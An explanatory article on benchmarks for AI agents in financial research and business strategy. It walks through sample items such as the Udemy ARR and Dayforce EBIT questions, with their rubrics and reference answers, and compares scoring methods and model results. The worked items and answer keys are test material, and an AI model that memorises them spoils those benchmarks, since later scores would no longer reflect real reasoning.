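# Benchmarks for AI agents on business and economic analysis: what they test, and how expert-curated and synthetic questions differ

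## What is a business-analysis benchmark made of?

In AI research, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed marking method, used to compare AI systems. The tasks in business-analysis benchmarks come from the work of financial analysts, management consultants, economists and policy staff. Examples include valuing a company from its public filings, advising a hospital on a promotion, and predicting how a subsidy affects insurance take-up. Universities, AI companies and firms that sell AI tools to banks have published dozens of these benchmarks since 2025. The systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to a request.

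Some benchmarks ask a model one question and mark its single reply. Others test an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop. It can call tools, such as a web search or a program that does calculations, then read the results and act again until it submits an answer. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, files, instructions and limit on steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. Changing the instructions alone can change the score. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), prompting OpenAI's GPT-5 to check its files for errors and inspect their layout before submitting raised the rate at which human experts preferred its work by 5 percentage points.

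An item is one test question or task, together with its grading key and any materials, such as a case study or a folder of spreadsheets. Some items come with no materials, and the agent has to search for information. The key usually contains a reference answer, which the item's makers treat as correct. It often also contains a rubric, a list of criteria that can be checked separately and sometimes carry weights. Many makers use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade answers by comparing them with the key.

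### One item, from question to marks

BigFinanceBench is a set of 928 financial-research items written by current and former finance professionals. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes one item with its full rubric and a complete record of an agent's attempt. The item is about Udemy Business, the part of the online-course company Udemy that sells subscriptions to employers.

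Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of active subscriptions, which differs from the revenue in the accounts. The net dollar retention rate is the share of last year's ARR that the same customers bring in a year later, after cancellations and upgrades. The task is to calculate how much Udemy Business's ARR would grow between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 if retention across all customers moved to the level Udemy reports for its large customers and new customers added $25M.

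The agent has to find two numbers for itself, the starting ARR ($527.20M) and the large-customer retention rate (97%). The rest is arithmetic:

- retained ARR: $527.20M × 0.97 = $511.38M
- ARR a year later: $511.38M + $25M = $536.38M
- increase: $536.38M − $527.20M = $9.18M
- growth: $9.18M ÷ $527.20M = 1.74%

The reference answer is just "1.74%". The rubric has nine lines, and most of them concern the way there.

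The agent in the published record was Claude Opus 4.7, running in a harness that allowed 50 steps and provided five tools: web search, a search of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings, a page reader, a Python sandbox, and a tool for submitting the answer. The agent quickly found two retention rates through a web search, 93% for all business customers and 97% for large ones. It then tried to open two of Udemy's own pages, but neither attempt worked. It went to the SEC's copy of the quarterly results, found only a cover document, and used the filing index to find the attached press release, which gave the ARR. It then did the calculations in Python.

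| Rubric line | Points | Where the agent showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ARR is $527.20M | 1 | press release in the SEC filing |
| Large-customer retention is 97% | 3 | web search result |
| Retained ARR = starting ARR × large-customer retention | 2 | Python calculation |
| Retained ARR is $511.38M | 5 | submitted answer |
| New customers add $25M | 1 | Python calculation |
| Later ARR = retained ARR + new customers' ARR | 2 | Python calculation |
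| Later ARR is $536.38M | 5 | Python calculation |
| ARR grows by $9.18M | 1 or 3 (the paper has both) | Python calculation |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | Python calculation |

Two LLM judges, one of them Claude Opus 4.7 itself, read the visible record of the run, including tool calls, and gave it full marks. They credited the $511.38M line only because the agent stated that figure in its final answer, since the Python output did not include it. An agent that did the same sum without reporting the intermediate figure might well have lost 5 points.

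If an agent used the 93% rate instead, it would report that ARR falls by 2.26%, even if its arithmetic were flawless. It would keep 1 point for the starting ARR, 1 for the $25M and 2 for adding new customers' ARR to retained ARR, and lose the rest. Rogo, the company that built the benchmark, says its rubrics give credit for finding the right filing even when the agent later miscalculates. An agent does keep credit for steps before a mistake, but it loses most of the credit for later steps, because the rubric lines have to name exact values and a judge has to be able to mark each line without reading the others.

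### From marks to a score

A partial-credit score is the share of rubric points earned, averaged over items. A complete-answer score is the share of items on which the answer meets every criterion. The imaginary 93% run would add a little to an agent's partial-credit score and nothing to its complete-answer score. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores, named "Standard" and "Complete Answer", for BusinessCaseBench, a set of questions from business-school case studies. BigFinanceBench also measures final-answer accuracy, which depends only on whether the last figure is right.

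Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so benchmark makers often run each item several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the makers decide what counts as success. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks created by bankers, consultants and lawyers, requires an attempt to meet every criterion. Its pass@1 is therefore the share of tasks on which the agent meets all the criteria, averaged over eight runs.

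Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k attempts succeed, and it falls as k grows. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises as k grows. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and a way to estimate it. If c of an item's n runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This is C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 3, that is 20 groups out of 56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed success rate of 6/8 instead gives 42%, and this method overstates consistency on average. The overall pass^k score is the average of the estimates for all items.

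Because pass^k is calculated for each item and then averaged, it can distinguish between agents with the same pass@1. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every item has a pass@1 of 75% and a pass^3 of about 42%. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the items and always fails on the rest has the same pass@1, but its pass^3 is 75%. A firm could plan around the second agent's predictable failures, but it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

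Real systems differ in how consistently they solve the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives results for 507 business-workflow tasks, each attempted twenty times. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single-attempt success (pass@1), with 58.31%, but second on success in all twenty attempts (pass^20), with 46.89%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.60% all twenty times.

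None of these measures suits a slide deck or a client memo, which has no single correct answer. In GDPval, professionals from the relevant occupation rank unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by AI models. The win-or-tie rate is how often these graders judge the AI's output at least as good as the expert's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, prefer it to the win rate alone because some tasks leave little room to improve on a competent human's version. But because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the expert would score above 50%.

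### Where the items come from and what they demand

Two questions sort most of the field: who made the items, and what does an item demand?

Benchmark question sets fall into three types by origin. In an expert-curated set, practitioners wrote the questions or selected and corrected them one by one. In a synthetic set, a template, simulator or language model generated the questions, and people did spot checks at most. In a hybrid set, a model drafted questions from expert material, or experts built on a model's drafts, and people then reviewed the result.

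The simplest questions require looking up a published fact. For *EconWebArena*, Liu and Quan (2025) had several language models propose tasks, then curated them by hand. The final 360 tasks require an agent to find a specific figure on live economic websites. Questions at the next level require calculation. For *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) wrote microeconomics questions with blanks for the numbers, used a language model to rewrite them for settings such as medicine or sport, and filled in the blanks with a program. The model under test answers by multiple choice.

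Causal reasoning means predicting what an intervention does. In the basic task of *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a setting, a treatment and an outcome from a published economics or finance study, and has to predict whether the study reported a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect. Judgement is needed when competent people could defend different answers. In BusinessCaseBench, one question is whether a hospital should promote a division chief who is a brilliant clinician but a poor fit with its collaborative culture.

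Some items require a finished document. GDPval's deliverables include spreadsheets, reports and slides, such as a price quotation for a medical-equipment client. In APEX-Agents, by contrast, 422 of the 480 tasks end in a typed message and only 58 in a file. Finally, some items require a series of decisions, each of which affects what the agent learns next. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent in charge of purchasing, staff scheduling or pricing in a simulated business for 100 periods. The agent starts without knowing, for example, how demand responds to price, and has to learn this by trial and error.

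| Main demand | Benchmark | Origin of items | What takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | EconWebArena | hybrid | agent |
| Calculation | STEER-ME | synthetic | model answering once |
| Causal reasoning | EconCausal | synthetic, near the border with hybrid | model answering once |
| Judgement | BusinessCaseBench | hybrid | model answering once |
| Finished document | GDPval | expert-curated | agent |
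| Sustained decisions | EconEvals | synthetic | agent |

These categories overlap a little. EconCausal draws on expert material, since every study it uses appeared in a leading journal. But language models extracted and filtered the items, and three economics professors checked a sample of 206 out of more than ten thousand, so the set is synthetic by the definition above. BusinessCaseBench counts as hybrid because professors wrote the cases and model solutions, while software turned those solutions into rubrics and human annotators checked a subset. A single question can also test more than one skill. The Udemy item is mostly calculation but requires look-up, and across BigFinanceBench as a whole, retrieval lines carry about 30% of the points and calculation lines about 63%.

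### Agents and single answers

The last column of the table matters because people often cite tests of a single answer as evidence about agents. Patel and colleagues say explicitly that BusinessCaseBench leaves out information gathering and clarification, since the model gets the full case and replies once. According to Wang and colleagues, the well-known finance suites FinanceBench (short questions about company filings), ProfBench (scientific and business reports) and PRBench (finance and law) also have no agent harness, while the Finance Agent Benchmark and FinRetrieval do have one.

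In the Udemy run, the agent used almost all of its steps to find a press release. A version of the question for a model that answers in a single response would include the press release, so the model would only have to choose between two percentages and do four lines of arithmetic. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a model can reason from the right page, but weak evidence that an agent will find that page.

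### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can spoil a benchmark as it ages. It occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions, answers or source facts, so the model can reproduce an answer from training instead of deriving it. Benchmark makers can protect the questions by withholding them or generating new ones. Rogo has released 50 of the 928 BigFinanceBench items and withheld the rest, and Raman and colleagues can generate new questions at any time. Source facts are harder to protect. For example, a model trained on Udemy's press release may be able to reproduce the $527.2M figure without looking it up.

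In BusinessCaseBench, models scored 15 percentage points lower on finance questions about fictional firms than on those about real ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the real firms' accounts were in the training data. The gap is only a hint of how much this could matter, because the two groups contain different questions, and in six of the nine subjects the researchers could compare, the fictional cases were at least as easy as the real ones.

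A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models. This can happen below 100%, because some items are broken and unsolvable. Anthropic adds that near the top, large improvements in ability produce small gains in score, so progress can seem to stall when it has not. Saturation is only identifiable if the test has a known maximum. Fish and colleagues can compute the profit-maximising price for every period of their pricing simulation, so they know what a perfect run looks like. Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for profit, has no such maximum, and its makers accept that saturation "is not a precisely defined point" for their score.

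## What do financial-research benchmarks ask an agent to do?

Early finance benchmarks gave the model its evidence. In FinQA (2021), each question came with a page from a company's financial report, and the model had to find the right numbers in the text and tables and do a short calculation. FinanceBench (2023) used company filings rather than a single page, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a test of looking up single facts. Neither benchmark provided the tools an agent would need to search for evidence.

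*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to gather its own data. The paper cites an estimate from the consultancy PwC that junior finance staff sometimes spend up to 40% of their week gathering data.

### Finance Agent

Finance professionals wrote the benchmark's 537 questions. The agent receives a question, the date and four tools: Google search, a search of EDGAR (the SEC's public database of company filings), a tool that saves the text of a web page, and one that queries the saved text. The writers focused on documents from 2024 onwards, which most models of the time had not seen in training.

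One question is how Netflix's share buybacks in the last quarter of 2024 compared with those a year earlier. An analyst would open two annual reports and find the table of share purchases in each. After that, the analyst only has to add up three months from each table. Buybacks fell 79%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827.

The questions fall into nine categories, which the makers rate as easy, medium or hard. The easy categories are looking up numbers, looking up or summarising text, and simple calculations. They contain 282 questions, more than half the set. The medium categories cover retrieval from several documents, accounting adjustments, and whether a company beat its own forecasts. The hard categories are trends, market analysis and financial modelling, though some of these questions are short. One modelling question is how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it used its cash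 and short-term investments and borrowed up to twice its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

An LLM judge marks each answer point by point, and a further check looks for contradictions with the expert's answer. One question is about how gross profit per unit at Carvana, a used-car seller, changed between 2019 and 2024. The judge looks for the two yearly figures, the growth rate and two reasons for the growth. The question doesn't ask for reasons, so an agent that answered only what was asked would miss two of the five points.

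OpenAI's o3 had the best score in 2025, 46.8%, when each category was weighted equally. When each question was weighted equally, o3 scored 51.4% and came second to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 52.0%, so the claim by Bigeard and colleagues that no model passed 50% depends on the weighting. They also report a substantial gap between AI and human experts, but they have no accuracy figure for humans because the experts' answers are the answer key. They did measure time and cost per question, which were 16.8 minutes and $25.66 for the experts and about 3 minutes and $3.79 for o3.

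In early 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI updated its benchmark to *Finance Agent v1.1*. It kept the 537 questions and nine categories but replaced many vague dates, such as "current year", with fixed ones. It also changed the search tool, the instructions and the judge, then reran every model. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%. Better models surely account for much of the rise from 46.8%, but the two scores come from different versions of the test.

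#### Version 2: one wrong number can cost everything

The second version, documented in Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, has 927 questions: 27 public, 450 that companies can license, and 450 private ones used for the published scores. Vals AI dropped the easy look-up categories, added a calculator and a share-price tool, and reduced the rounding error it allows. It also made it a policy to expect insights that a skilled analyst would add unprompted, as happened in the Carvana question.

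The bigger change is to the marking, which gives each question several checks weighted by severity. Some checks are "dealbreakers", which cover facts or figures without which the answer is useless. An agent that fails a dealbreaker gets nothing for the question. Suppose a question has one dealbreaker, the main figure, worth half the marks and two minor checks worth a quarter each. An answer that fails only one minor check scores 75%, while an answer with the wrong main figure scores zero even if it passes both minor checks. BigFinanceBench would still give the second answer marks for its correct early steps.

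Version 2 was much harder. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on v1.1 but 51.51% on version 2, and DeepSeek V4 dropped from 60.39% to 44.08%. Gemini 4 Argon later scored 65.40%, the highest result when Vals AI last updated the results on 29 October 2026. The best complete-answer score was 55.79%.

The makers wanted each question to have a single unambiguous answer, which is hard to achieve in finance. One published question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. The AI answer that passed every check was that Centene owed no rebate in either year and came closer in 2020, based on company-wide medical costs of 86.2% of premiums in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025.

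But according to a note in the same answer, the minimum applies to individual plans, and Centene's accounts showed $294M owed under it at the end of 2025 and $238M at the end of 2020. A specialist could reasonably answer yes based on those liabilities, but an agent that did so would probably have lost marks for using knowledge beyond the question's assumptions.

#### The current version

Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. GPT-6.2 Astra was 27th with 60.75%.

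Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and nine points higher on the new version, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained twelve points, from 53.48% to 65.43%. These were the same models, so the new version must have been easier for them or graded more leniently, and the four-point rise in the top score since October is not evidence of progress. Gemini 4 Argon gained only about two points and Muse Spark Open fell slightly, so the new version also changed the ranking.

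The top ten models are now within four points of one another. Their prices differ far more than their scores. Fable 5.2 cost $4.83 per question, while Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% for $0.18. Vals AI retired another of its finance tests at a similar score level. It declared *CorpFin*, which tests understanding of long credit agreements, saturated in August 2026, when the best score was 73.19%. Finance Agent may soon stop being useful for ranking the best models, even though about 30% of the credit remains unearned.

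### BigFinanceBench

Finance Agent's score shows that an agent failed, but little about where. BigFinanceBench, the source of the Udemy example, is better for locating failures. It has 15,656 grading criteria for 928 items, or about 17 per item. Most of the answers are short (70% have 20 characters or fewer), so nearly all the detail comes from grading the work behind them.

The harness is the same as in the Udemy run, with five tools and a limit of 50 steps. The agent can use only public sources, not the paid databases that most banks rely on, and it cannot ask the client what a question means. Wang and colleagues divide the rubric into three stages: retrieval, definition (stating a formula or method) and calculation.

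| Stage | Share of rubric lines | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 47.9% | 29.5% |
| Definition | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Calculation | 43.7% | 63.2% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.5% |

At first sight this makes BigFinanceBench mainly a test of arithmetic. One of its harder items shows why that is misleading.

#### The Dayforce item

Dayforce sells payroll and personnel software. The question is whether its adjusted EBIT (earnings before interest and tax, with some costs added back by management) is overstated if capitalised software is treated as a real cost, and by how much.

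A company that develops software can capitalise the spending. Instead of deducting it all from this year's profit, the company records it as an asset and deducts a part each year, which accountants call amortisation. For 2024, Dayforce's management got from the official profit figure to its adjusted one like this:

- EBIT under standard US accounting rules: $104.1M
- plus pay in the form of shares: $156.6M
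- plus amortisation: $120.0M
- plus other items: $29.8M
- adjusted EBIT: $410.5M

The agent has to work out what makes up the $120.0M. The rubric gives credit for realising that this requires another search of Dayforce's filings, and then for finding that $70.7M of the total is amortisation of capitalised software.

Because management added the amortisation back, adjusted EBIT includes no cost for this software, from either this year's spending or past spending. The right correction is to deduct the whole $90.1M that Dayforce capitalised during the year, which leaves $320.4M. If the $70.7M of amortisation had still been included as a cost, deducting $90.1M would have counted software costs twice, and the right correction would have been the difference, $19.4M. An agent that answered $19.4M would have found the correct numbers and subtracted them correctly, but misunderstood what management's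 figure includes.

The item is also ambiguous, because "capitalized software expense" could mean the yearly amortisation instead of the spending. An analyst who read it that way would deduct $70.7M. The reference answer allows only $90.1M, although Wang and colleagues wanted questions on which any expert using a legitimate method would reach the same figure.

#### Where the agents failed

As of June 2026 the best rubric score was 58.8%, shared by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 just behind. Ten models took the test:

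| Model | Rubric score | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.3% | 6.6% |

These scores are low partly because the question writers kept only questions that at least two existing AI systems got wrong. The scores are also out of date as a guide to the best systems, though the pattern of failure is more likely to last. On Finance Agent v2, Opus 4.7 was almost 14 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, which did not exist when Wang and colleagues ran their test.

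Final-answer accuracy is on average 16 points below the rubric score, since agents often do part of the work correctly but still get the wrong number. The two measures rank 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order. The clearest exception is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Pro's final-answer accuracy was 8.7 points higher, but Flash scored 2.3 points higher on the rubric. This could be because Pro shows less of its working, though Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause. A bank might prefer Flash if it wants to check the working, and would prefer Pro if it only wants the number.

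Wang and colleagues argue that calculation only looks like the weakest stage in the raw scores because an agent that starts from the wrong number loses the calculation points too, as in the imaginary 93% run on the Udemy item. So they looked separately at runs that earned full marks for retrieval and definition. In these runs, every model except GPT-5.4 Mini earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. The ten models differed mainly in how often they earned full marks on those two stages. Opus 4.7 did so in 440 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 181.

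The 84–88% figure probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because runs with perfect inputs are more common on easy questions, where the calculation is likely to be easy too. Even among these runs, results varied far more between questions than between models. After adjusting for which questions each model had reached, the nine models differed by about 5 points, while hard and easy questions differed by about 50.

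The "retrieval" category also includes some judgements about accounting, because a program sorted the rubric lines into stages by their first verb and counted any line that starts with "identifies" or "notes" as retrieval. One such line in the Dayforce rubric gives 2 points for recognising that the figure for share-based pay includes no software amortisation. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that agents often fail before the arithmetic begins, either because they do not find the right figure or because they do not understand what it includes.

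Some failures were more basic, in that the agent never submitted an answer. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash used up all 50 steps first in about a third of their runs. Gemma 4 31B ended 83% of its runs by writing a reply instead of calling the submission tool. A different harness might fix some of this, for instance by warning an agent that it is running out of steps.

The better models also scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions that needed an 8-K than on questions that needed an annual report. Companies use 8-Ks to announce events such as quarterly results or a takeover, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the form's looser format caused the lower scores. The three leading models were almost tied overall but were good at different things. Choosing a model for each question by the type of work and source would have scored 4.5 points higher than using the best single model.

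### OfficeQA Pro: the same search without the accounting

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) requires little of the judgement that makes the Dayforce item hard. Its 133 questions are about issues of the US Treasury Bulletin spanning more than eighty years, an official publication full of tables on taxes, debt and customs duties. A companion set has 113 easier questions. Every question has one unambiguous answer, so a program can mark the responses without an LLM judge to interpret a rubric.

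The agent has to find the right table in a large, fixed collection of documents whose layout changes from decade to decade. Some questions need a single page and others more than twenty, and 11% draw on three or more issues. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), which used 100 questions from the two sets, lists the issues that hold each answer. One hard question needs the March issues from 1985 to 1988.

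The calculations are more demanding than in most company research. In *OfficeQA Pro*, 62% of the questions require more than basic arithmetic, such as fitting a straight line to a series of figures (linear regression). The agent also needs a number from outside the bulletins, such as a historical exchange rate, for 22% of the questions, and has to read a chart for 3%. These groups can overlap.

The Treasury revises its figures, so the same quantity can appear in several issues of its bulletin with different values. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which used the bulletins to test a method of training agents, instructs the agent to use the latest revision unless the question names a date, and not to trust the first value it finds. This advice is sensible, but it makes the test slightly easier than it would be for an agent that had to discover the problem by itself, even if the questions were identical.

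OfficeQA Pro tests only whether an agent can find a figure, read it correctly and do statistics with it. A low score cannot come from a dispute about what counts as profit. But the answer alone doesn't show what went wrong, because an agent scores zero whether it misreads a column or gets the regression wrong. A high score would be little evidence that an agent could handle Dayforce's accounts.

### Which skills now hold up

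The most recent scores for separate skills come from Finance Agent v2. The table gives the best score any model reached in each category by 29 October 2026, and no single model achieved all of them.

| Category | Typical task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | compare results with earlier forecasts | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | compare firms' stated priorities | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | calculate growth rates or debt ratios | 81.8% |
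| Market analysis | explain how a share price reacted to news | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | track changes in how a firm reports | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | reconcile official and adjusted profit | 60.5% |
| Comparables | value a firm against similar ones | 52.0% |
| Precedents | compare the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | value a firm from projected cash flows | 34.5% |

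Agents come closest to being reliable when they extract reported figures and do a standard calculation with them. The best model still loses almost a fifth of the credit on these tasks, so someone has to check the numbers, but checking a growth rate against two filings is quick.

Scores drop when the agent has to make figures comparable before using them, from 81.8% for general calculations to 60.5% for adjustments and about 50% for comparables and precedents. Two companies may define adjusted profit differently, or one may owe lease payments that appear only in a footnote. The agent has to notice this and correct for it, and the Dayforce item tests this skill. The drop fits what Wang and colleagues found with older models, which had more trouble knowing which numbers to use than doing the arithmetic.

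Financial modelling is also hard because a valuation links many steps, so an early error changes everything after it. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. The marking is also strict. Vals AI describes a run in which GPT 5.4 Nano spent 27 turns on a valuation, doing one calculation at a time, and its final numbers were close to the target but outside the tolerance. A valuation that is slightly off may still be usable, since the growth forecasts behind it are guesses anyway. The 34.5% figure therefore reflects some near misses as well as real failures.

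Newer models show the same weakness on much longer jobs. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested 22 combinations of model and settings on 21 private-equity and investment-banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, met 57.6% of the criteria. Leading models often did correct calculations on the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed the decision and then ignored it. On Finance Agent v2.1, GPT-6 Astra ranks 31st, behind several models that cost a few cents per question. The two benchmarks use different harnesses as well as different tasks, but a buyer who looked only at Finance Agent could easily rule out the model that did best on the longer *DeepFinance* tasks.

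## How do benchmarks test strategy and business judgement?

Most financial-research questions have an answer that a second analyst could check. Questions of strategy often don't. Two experienced consultants can read the same file on a company, make opposite recommendations and both do competent work. Anyone who wants to mark such answers has to decide whose reasoning counts as the standard. It could be a professor who teaches the case, analysts who follow the company, or a consultant who made up the problem. (Strategy simulations avoid the choice by letting a simulated market decide.)

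Most benchmark makers then turn that reasoning into a rubric that a grader can apply. PRBench and ProfBench established the usual method, in which an LLM judge checks long written answers against rubrics written by experts. This works well when good answers differ only in wording or structure, but less well when a good answer makes different points from the expert's, because the rubric gives those points no credit.

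### BusinessCaseBench: the instructor's answer

Business schools teach with cases, which are narratives about an organisation facing a decision. Publishers supply instructors with a written solution to each case. In July 2026, Patel and colleagues turned 238 cases and their solutions into 615 questions across eighteen subjects. One question requires a valuation of a luxury carmaker at its stock-market flotation, and another requires a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement. Patel and colleagues class 339 of the questions as subjective.

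Google's Gemini 2.5 models extracted the questions and reference answers from the instructors' solutions, and the makers excluded any question without an explicit answer there. People then reviewed all the remaining questions and reference answers. The automatically written rubrics have about 14 one-point criteria each. An invented sample rubric, on whether a company should enter the European market, gives points for sizing the market, citing the strength of competitors, discussing break-even, noting regulatory risk, and stating clearly whether to enter or wait. As worded, the last criterion gives the point for either choice, so a rubric like this rewards covering the argument more than reaching the right decision.

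| Model | Partial-credit score | Complete-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion on about half the questions. Its average was 88.4%, so it must have scored about 77% on the other half, missing roughly three criteria out of 14. Kartik Hosanagar, one of the benchmark's makers, writes in *AI versus the MBA* that the typical omissions are a stakeholder, a key assumption, an implementation problem, or the last step to a usable recommendation. Hosanagar doubts that MBA students at top schools would score much higher on the strict measure. That may well be right, but there are no student scores to test this.

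The complete-answer score also relies on the instructor's list being the right one. Three experienced case graders each wrote a rubric for the same ten answers before seeing the automatic one. Their rubrics differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average, and fewer than half of the pairs of human scores were within 10 points. On one answer, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. An answer that meets every criterion on one expert's list would often miss some on another's, so 49.6% is probably a harsh measure of quality.

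The partial-credit score is probably too generous. On those ten answers, the LLM judge's scores were on average 6.4 points higher than the human graders'. The rubrics also include no deductions for padding or for false statements outside the checklist, and the model is told to answer thoroughly. A model can therefore raise its score by listing as many considerations as possible, whereas a client usually pays to learn which few matter.

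#### Little room left at the top

GPT-5.4 scored 23.3 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, which came out about two years earlier, but only 2.3 points higher than GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 did no better than Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller model. Patel and colleagues suggest that the two Claude models share much of their training data, and that the developer trained Fable 5 with more emphasis on software engineering.

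Another possible explanation is that some of the remaining points reflect one instructor's particular emphasis, which a better model wouldn't necessarily match. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all missed the same 6.2% of the criteria. Choosing the best of their three answers to each question would have scored 92.8%. The best models already score close to that on partial credit, so this measure has little room left to separate them.

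#### Numbers, words and made-up firms

Scores were only slightly lower on numerical questions (82.3%) than on the rest (87.2%), and they differed by less than a point between subjective and objective questions. Question type and subject together explain only about 5% of the variation in scores between questions, while the particular case explains about 22%.

Open-ended subjects look harder when only complete answers count. Strategy and decision analysis had similar partial-credit scores, 89.5% and 91.9%. But the three main models gave complete answers to 41.5% of the strategy questions and 82.5% of the decision-analysis questions, which are almost all numerical. The models covered most of what the instructor said about strategy, but more than half of their answers left something out.

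On finance questions, the score was 85.9% for the 55 about real firms and 70.9% for the 32 about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that contamination explains this 15-point gap. They searched several open training datasets for short strings from the cases and found none, but this doesn't count against their hypothesis, because a model can learn a company's revenue without seeing the case.

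The accounting results are a better reason for doubt, because those questions also depend on company accounts, yet the gap there was only 2.7 points. Questions from the same case also tend to be similarly difficult, so a few hard cases could have pulled down the average for 32 questions. Changing the names and figures in the real cases and running the models again would directly test whether they had relied on memory. If scores fell towards 71%, they probably had.

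### Hedge-Bench: what two analysts discussed

Trata, a research company, arranges and records phone calls between pairs of hedge-fund analysts about a public company they both know. *Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 tasks built from these calls and chosen partly for their difficulty. One example question is how the betting company DraftKings should allow for prediction markets when it forecasts its revenue.

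The agent receives a topic, a short list of themes to address, and a folder of company filings, earnings-call transcripts and news dated before the call. It has to take a clear position, deal with the strongest evidence against it, and cite a file for every claim.

A theme is a line of inquiry, and a move is a specific point that an analyst would make within it. One published theme is about Iridium, a satellite-communications company whose network uses the L-band, a range of fairly low radio frequencies. The theme is why this protects Iridium's military business, and it has three moves:

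- the signals get through storms, heavy cloud and foliage
- they are reliable for voice and small amounts of data, while high-frequency broadband is vulnerable
- they suit vehicles on the move, which often lose their line of sight to a satellite

If a theme has *n* moves, the agent covers it by making at least max(1, min(*n* − 1, 3)) of them. That is two out of three, three out of four, or three out of five. The number of themes covered then determines the score for the task:

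| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | covers every theme and reconciles conflicting evidence |
| 3 | covers every theme but does not reconcile the evidence |
| 2 | covers at least two themes, but not all |
| 1 | covers one theme |
| 0 | covers none |

Only a score of 4 out of 4 counts as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, averaging 1.92 with a pass@1 just under 16%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.84, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both averaged 1.68.

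The pass rate understates how well the agents did. Sonnet 4.6 covered 56.4% of the themes, and a standard task has three or four. If it covered each theme independently at that rate, it would cover every theme in about 18% of three-theme tasks and 10% of four-theme tasks. A pass rate near 15% is therefore roughly what to expect from an agent that covers slightly more than half the themes.

Sonnet 4.6 did worse on Hedge-Bench than on BusinessCaseBench, even on a more comparable measure. It made 67% of the required moves on Hedge-Bench and met 88% of the criteria on BusinessCaseBench. Part of the reason may be that Hedge-Bench requires the agent to find its evidence in a folder, while BusinessCaseBench provides one document that contains everything relevant.

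#### Is the grading deterministic?

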